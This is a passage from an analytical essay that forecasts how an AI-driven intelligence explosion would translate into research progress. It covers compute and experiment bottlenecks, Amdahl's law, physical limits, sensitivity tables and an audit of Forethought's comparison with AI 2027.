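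An AI with excellent taste still has to run experiments, and more AI workers may not make up for a lack of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, compute and research labour are substitutes, so a company could replace some of one with the other. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, the two became complements, so extra labour helps less and less unless compute grows too.

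The disagreement is over whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to those runs, but that nobody knows whether they must. The AI Futures Project's forecasters are just as unsure about compute. They estimate, with a 90% range, that unlimited coding labour would make research 2 to about 200 times faster.

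Some people argue that the slowest part of research sets a firm limit. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Here f is the share of the work that stays at the old speed, and k is the speed-up of everything else. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to science as a whole. If 10% of the work consists of insights that each depend on the last, and AI can't speed those up, then science can't go more than ten times faster, even if the other 90% takes no time at all. The paper describes a tenfold speed-up of that 90% as plausible. By the formula, that would make science 5.3 times faster overall, so a century of progress would take 19 years.

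Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better choices can remove steps as well as speed them up. Suppose implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. If the AI chooses experiments so well that the project needs only a tenth as many, the whole project can still go ten times faster. Their reply works when skill reduces the number of steps. A fast AI can also think through a chain of insights sooner, but extra copies don't speed this up if each insight depends on the one before.

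The reply doesn't apply to steps that nobody can skip. Halstead partly accounts for these by assuming, in a quarter of simulations, that progress from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts in nearly everything takes at least six months.

### Other fields

To see whether extra skill would accomplish more in another field, Redwood Research suggests comparing people who are good at it, perhaps two SDs above average, with the very best. If the best achieve far more, as they seem to in AI research, the benefit of more skill probably doesn't vanish immediately above the human range. But six SDs above the best human is a larger gap than the one between the median and the best. The benefit could fall sharply soon after the best human, and comparing humans wouldn't reveal it.

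Choosing cleverly what to try adds little when tests are quick and cheap, because a company can try thousands of options and keep what works. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes this point and contrasts such testing with physical science, where researchers have to build equipment, follow safety rules and sometimes observe for a long time. They can run experiments in parallel, but they often need one result before they can choose the next experiment. A superintelligence would also have to wait for those results, and most of its hypotheses would still be wrong.

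Skill therefore seems most valuable where running every experiment would be too expensive, but each one is quick enough that a good choice soon produces results. AI research fits this description well, so its speed-ups are probably a poor guide to slower fields.

Medicine provides a contrast. Suppose finding a treatment takes ten years of short experiments, run one after another, and doctors then have to follow patients for five years to learn whether the treatment is safe.

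| Choice of experiments | Finding the treatment | Following patients | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 years | 5 years | 1x |
| 10 times better | 1 year | 5 years | 2.5x |
| 100 times better | 5 weeks | 5 years | 2.9x |

The first tenfold improvement saves nine years, while the second saves less than one. Further skill would help only if the AI found a way to shorten the follow-up, such as an early blood test that reliably predicts later harm. Researchers would need data from real patients to show that such a test works.

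Collecting data can be the slowest step even when nobody has to build anything. An economist who wants to know how a tax changes behaviour has to wait for people to respond to it. According to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), if reasoning, coding and analysis were abundant, science would still be limited by the need to choose what to study, get physical evidence, check results, establish trust, and have institutions with the authority to decide. A more skilled AI could help directly with choosing what to study, and perhaps with checking results, but it couldn't replace physical evidence from a telescope or a regulator's authority to approve something.

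Work in some fields, including much of mathematics and some kinds of simulation, can be done entirely on a computer. Physical constraints mostly don't apply to this work, but organising it can still be difficult. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that progress may hit a limit even with millions of automated researchers if they can't divide their work and combine the results efficiently.

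### What six OOMs might achieve in the physical world

Construction and physical experiments would slow technological progress, but perhaps not by much over a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a simple model in which a roughly 1,000-fold increase in research effort is enough for more than a century of technological progress in ten years. The paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and building equipment. It projects that AI research effort will grow by far more than that, and concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. But the extra factor of ten is an assumption, and it would be much too small in a field where most of the time is spent waiting for experiments or construction.

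Greenblatt's forecast covers a much shorter period. After six OOMs, the company has AI systems equivalent to four billion workers, each much more capable than the best human. Greenblatt thinks that even if AI improved no further, they would have about a 50% chance of changing technology within a year as much as an extreme form of atomically precise manufacturing (building objects by placing individual atoms) would. They wouldn't need to use that particular technology. They might, for instance, quickly build far more computers and use simulations in place of many experiments. Greenblatt is very uncertain about the estimate and could easily change it.

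Genewein and colleagues are more cautious, stressing that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Even AI far beyond human level, they say, might not be able to cure ageing, reshape matter with tiny robots or restore the climate. Physical laws and the difficulty of some computations limit it, and any system needs a certain amount of data to learn from. It would also depend on natural resources, the machines through which it acts, and what the law allows.

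They also point out that discoveries often get harder to make as a field advances, so research effort has to keep growing to maintain the same pace. AI would increase the effort available, but progress would speed up only if that effort grew faster than the effort required. Early measurements may not show which will grow faster, because both rates can change.

One year is very short for physical work. An AI thinking at 200 times human speed could do nearly 17 years of thinking during a month-long experiment. It could plan the next experiment very well and run thousands of others in parallel, but it could complete only twelve such experiments in a row in a year. Greenblatt's 50% therefore depends heavily on how much of the physical work simulations could replace. For technologies that need long chains of physical tests, the chance of success within a year should be much lower.

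## Run the whole conversion and state its uncertainty

The table below runs the whole conversion for explosions of three sizes, which cover most of the published disagreement. One OOM is near the limit that Erdil and Barnett expect. Their *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that a software explosion would fizzle out after less than one OOM if research depends on compute as much as US manufacturing depends on capital. Three OOMs is three years of progress at tenfold a year. Eleven OOMs is the middle of Forethought's range for how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

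The growth rate of 10- to 15-fold a year comes from the section on years of progress. Greenblatt's exchange rate for copies and speed comes from the section on dividing the gain. The figure of 1.2 SDs per OOM comes from the section on human skill, and the milestones come from the ladder.

| | Rule | 1 OOM | 3 OOMs | 11 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of progress | 1 to 1.2 OOMs a year | 0.8 to 1 | 2.5 to 3 | 9 to 11 |
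| Copies | 3x per OOM | 3x | 27x | about 180,000x |
| Speed | 1.25x per OOM | 1.25x | about 2x | about 12x |
| Instances, and their speed relative to a human | Start with 20,000 at 50x | 60,000 at about 60x | 540,000 at about 100x | 3.5 billion at about 580x |
| Gain in skill (SDs) | 1.2 per OOM | 1.2 | 3.6 | 13.2 |
| Lead over the best human in AI research (SDs) | Start at −0.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 12.7 |
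| Lead over the best human in other fields (SDs) | Start at −1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 12.2 |
| Highest milestone passed | | TED-AI, barely | TED-AI, about halfway to SIAR | ASI |

After one OOM, the company has three times as many AI researchers as it started with, and each is a little better than the best human. In AI research, each matches the best person from about 80 professions of two million people each. Their lead in other fields is only 0.2 SDs, so the chance that they count as TED-AI is close to even. If the explosion stopped at half an OOM, the AI would gain 0.6 SDs, enough for SAR but not for TED-AI.

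Three OOMs take the AI to about eight SDs above the median in AI research. Redwood Research guesses that human variation ends between seven and nine SDs above the median, so these systems would be roughly as good as a human could possibly be, and there would be half a million of them. The median-to-best model gives a similar answer. If AI needs two to three years of progress to cross three SDs, three more years add 3 to 4.5 SDs.

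The eleven-OOM column is much less reliable. Forethought gets the eleven from two guesses. The first is that a person's first 30 years of learning take the equivalent of about 10^24 operations, so if the company trains its first automated researcher with 10^28, training could become about four OOMs more efficient before it matches human learning. The second is that better data and learning algorithms might add another 4 to 10 OOMs. A critic called for a much wider range, and Forethought agreed that this was fair.

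The number of copies in this column is especially hard to believe. The company starts with about 10^15 operations per second for each worker-equivalent. After eleven OOMs, it would have to run each one on about 5 × 10^8, far fewer than an ordinary phone can perform. Extra copies depend on cutting the compute needed for a fixed capability, and Forethought thinks there may be much less than eleven OOMs of room for that.

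ASI is also doubtful, because AI 2027's allowance for imperfect transfer between fields would raise the requirement to about 13 OOMs.

### Low and high choices

The next table repeats the three-OOM case with lower and higher values for two inputs. The ranges are illustrative, not confidence intervals. The low slope, 0.5 SDs per OOM, is roughly what GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's SAT scores alone would imply. The high slope, 2.5, is towards the lower end of Greenblatt's estimates from Go and from human brains.

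The other input is the discount for holding hardware fixed, which is either one half or zero, depending on how the forecaster arrived at three OOMs.

| SDs per OOM | Lead in AI research, no discount (3 OOMs) | Lead in AI research, half discount (1.5 OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 SDs, TED-AI | 0.25 SDs, SAR |
| 1.2 | 3.1 SDs, TED-AI | 1.3 SDs, TED-AI |
| 2.5 | 7.0 SDs, SIAR | 3.25 SDs, TED-AI |

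The lead depends most on the slope. With no discount, raising the slope from 0.5 to 2.5 SDs per OOM adds six SDs to the lead, while removing the discount at the central slope adds only 1.8. Even the narrower range of 0.7 to 1.5 SDs per OOM gives leads from 1.6 to 4.0 SDs.

The starting point can matter more than the discount. Some forecasters start counting OOMs when AI automates coding, rather than when it automates all research. With Kokotajlo's settings in the AI Futures Project's model, AI has the research taste of a company's median researcher when it makes coding about ten times faster. That is 3.5 SDs below the best human, so three OOMs at the central slope would put the AI 0.1 SDs above the best human.

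The slope doesn't affect the size of the workforce. The discount cuts the growth in copies from 27x to about 5x and the gain in speed from 2x to 1.4x. But the starting number of workers is even less certain, given the 800-fold spread in Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI.

### Errors that cancel and errors that compound

The gain in skill is the size of the explosion in OOMs multiplied by the SDs per OOM. Both inputs depend on how past OOMs were counted, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent.

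Take the slope from the exams that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both sat. A strict counter who puts the two models one OOM apart gets 1.2 SDs per OOM, and a generous counter who puts them 1.5 apart gets 0.8. If the generous counter also sees 50% more OOMs in the coming explosion, the two agree about the result:

| | Slope from the strict count (1.2) | Slope from the generous count (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict size (3 OOMs) | 3.6 SDs | 2.4 SDs |
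| Generous size (4.5 OOMs) | 5.4 SDs | 3.6 SDs |

A forecaster who takes the size from one source and the slope from another can get 2.4 or 5.4, even though the people who did the counts don't disagree about how good the AI will be.

In practice the errors cancel only partly, because most of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from extra hardware, which a generous estimate of software progress doesn't change. They don't cancel at all for the number of copies, since Greenblatt's figure of threefold growth per OOM isn't based on exam results. The strict counter therefore expects 27 times as many copies, and the generous one 140 times as many.

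Other errors reinforce each other. In the AI Futures Project's model, the slope also helps determine whether a large explosion happens. With the model's December 2025 central values, better research taste alone makes progress accelerate only if the slope is above about 1.7 SDs per OOM. Each doubling of research speed would take about 20% less time than the one before at a slope of 2.5, but more than five times as long at 0.5. Steeper slopes therefore tend to come with larger explosions. The low corner of the sensitivity table is hard to reach by software alone, and in the high corner progress might not stop at three OOMs.

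The effect on the final range can be large. If a and b are the errors in size and slope, measured in logarithms, and ρ is the correlation between them, then:

combined error = √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

Suppose each input could be wrong by a factor of two either way. If the errors are independent, the central estimate of a 3.6 SD gain has a range of 1.4 to 9.6. If the errors have a correlation of −0.5, the range shrinks to 1.8 to 7.2, and at +0.5 it grows to 1.1 to 12. These ranges are illustrative too, because nobody has measured the correlation.

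Published simulations handle these links differently. Forethought uses r for the returns to software research (central value 1.2), p for how much extra labour speeds up progress (0.3), and β for how quickly improvements get harder to find (0.25), where r = p/β. Its simulation samples r and p and calculates β from them, because the best evidence is about r. If it sampled a p of 0.6 and kept β at 0.25, r would double to 2.4, contradicting that evidence. Keeping r at 1.2 instead raises β to 0.5.

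The AI Futures Project deliberately links how fast AI improves at coding to how fast it improves at research taste. In 17% of its December 2025 simulations, progress after automation accelerated at least as sharply as in AI 2027's model. The share was 35% among simulations in which superhuman coders arrived in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early automation and a fast explosion go together. If automation comes late, companies will have built up a huge stock of compute, which could make the explosion very fast.

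### A checklist for other people's conversions

The faults below are easy to miss because each step can look reasonable by itself. The last column shows how each fault could affect a forecast of three OOMs or three years.

| Fault | Symptom | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed units | The size and the yearly rate come from different sources, or a figure changes when you convert it back | Ten doublings equal five years of software progress if they are doublings of training efficiency, but 2.5 if they are doublings of equally useful copies |
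| A multiplier measured down but used up | The evidence is about matching old models cheaply, while the conclusion is about how good the best model will be | Three OOMs become 3.1 to 4.2, or nothing at the frontier if the gain came from distillation |
| An accelerated baseline | "Recent progress" has no dates, or the dates include 2026 | Three years mean 7 OOMs instead of 3.5 |
| The same gain spent twice | Copies and quality both grow as if each had received the whole gain | 1,000 times as many copies instead of 27, with no loss of quality |
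| An unstated comparison group | The forecaster counts gaps between "median" and "best" without naming the population | One gap could be two SDs or five |
| One field taken for all | The evidence is from mathematics or programming, and the conclusion is about experts in general | A lead of 7.5 SDs in mathematics could go with 0.1 in a field with slow feedback, using the invented starting points from the section on AI beyond the experts |

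Converting a number into another unit and back is a quick way to find mixed units. Forethought converts its eleven OOMs into eleven years, at tenfold growth a year. Its simulation then converts those years into 44 doublings of effective compute, at four a year. But four doublings a year is 16-fold growth instead of tenfold, so 44 doublings are 13.2 OOMs. The simulation therefore gives software about two OOMs more room to improve than the text does.

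### Checking Forethought's comparison with AI 2027

Forethought's estimate that an explosion has about a 20% chance of being faster than AI 2027's median forecast depends on a conversion in a footnote. It goes through most of the usual steps in reverse, from a milestone to years of progress. AI 2027's median is eight months from a superhuman coder, which Forethought treats as roughly equal to its own first automated researchers, to a SIAR. The calculation goes as follows:

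1. The median researcher at an AI company is about the 1,000th-best in the world, so the gap from median to best is a 1,000-fold improvement in rank.
2. A SIAR is two such gaps above the best human, which makes a million-fold improvement.
3. The first automated researchers match the company's average researcher, who is about 100-fold in rank below the best. The total is therefore 100 million-fold, or eight orders of magnitude.
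4. By Greenblatt's estimate, that takes six OOMs of effective compute, or about six years of progress.

AI 2027 would then be forecasting six years of progress in eight months, nine times the ordinary pace.

The baseline is sound because Forethought measures speed-ups against 2020 to 2024. The units are slightly mismatched because six OOMs would equal five years at Greenblatt's own rate of 15-fold a year, rather than six years at tenfold a year. The direction of measurement causes no obvious problem, though the tenfold rate includes some efficiency gains measured downward.

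The footnote counts compute for extra copies that aren't needed, which is the opposite of the usual mistake. In AI 2027, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) needs no more copies than a superhuman coder, but Greenblatt's six OOMs include enough compute to run a thousand times as many. Greenblatt estimates that putting everything into quality would reduce the six OOMs to between 5.1 and 5.6.

The comparison group matters much more. Forethought says clearly whom it means, but its median researcher is far more skilled than Greenblatt's, who is 1.5 SDs above the median of the profession and ranks about 130,000th out of two million. Forethought also uses the rank scale, which Greenblatt considers too slow above the human range. This table changes one choice at a time:

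| Median researcher at the company | Scale | OOMs to SIAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000th-best | 20-fold in rank per OOM | 6 |
| 1,000th-best | 1.2 SDs per OOM | 3.5 |
| About 130,000th-best | 1.2 SDs per OOM | 5.8 |

For the middle row, the 1,000th-best, 100th-best and best people are about 3.3, 3.9 and 4.9 SDs above the median. The gap between the 1,000th-best and the best is 1.6 SDs, so a SIAR is at 8.1, which is 4.2 SDs above the starting point, the 100th-best person. Forethought's answer of six OOMs may be about right, but only because a very skilled comparison group offsets a slow scale. With the same group and the better scale, AI 2027 would forecast 3.5 years of progress in eight months. That is close to Forethought's own median, since its simulation gives a 41% chance of at least three years of progress in four months and a 57% chance of that much in twelve months.

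Forethought supposes that reaching ASI takes another four years of progress, made in five months, for a total of ten years of progress in 13 months. It doesn't derive the four years, but the total is close to the ladder of milestones' 9.2 OOMs, a figure that doesn't depend on who counts as a company's median researcher. The weak point is again transfer between fields. If ASI takes 13 OOMs, 13 years of progress would have to happen in the same 13 months. If the pace stays constant after Forethought's initial speed-up, the chance of progress that fast is about 10%, half of Forethought's figure.
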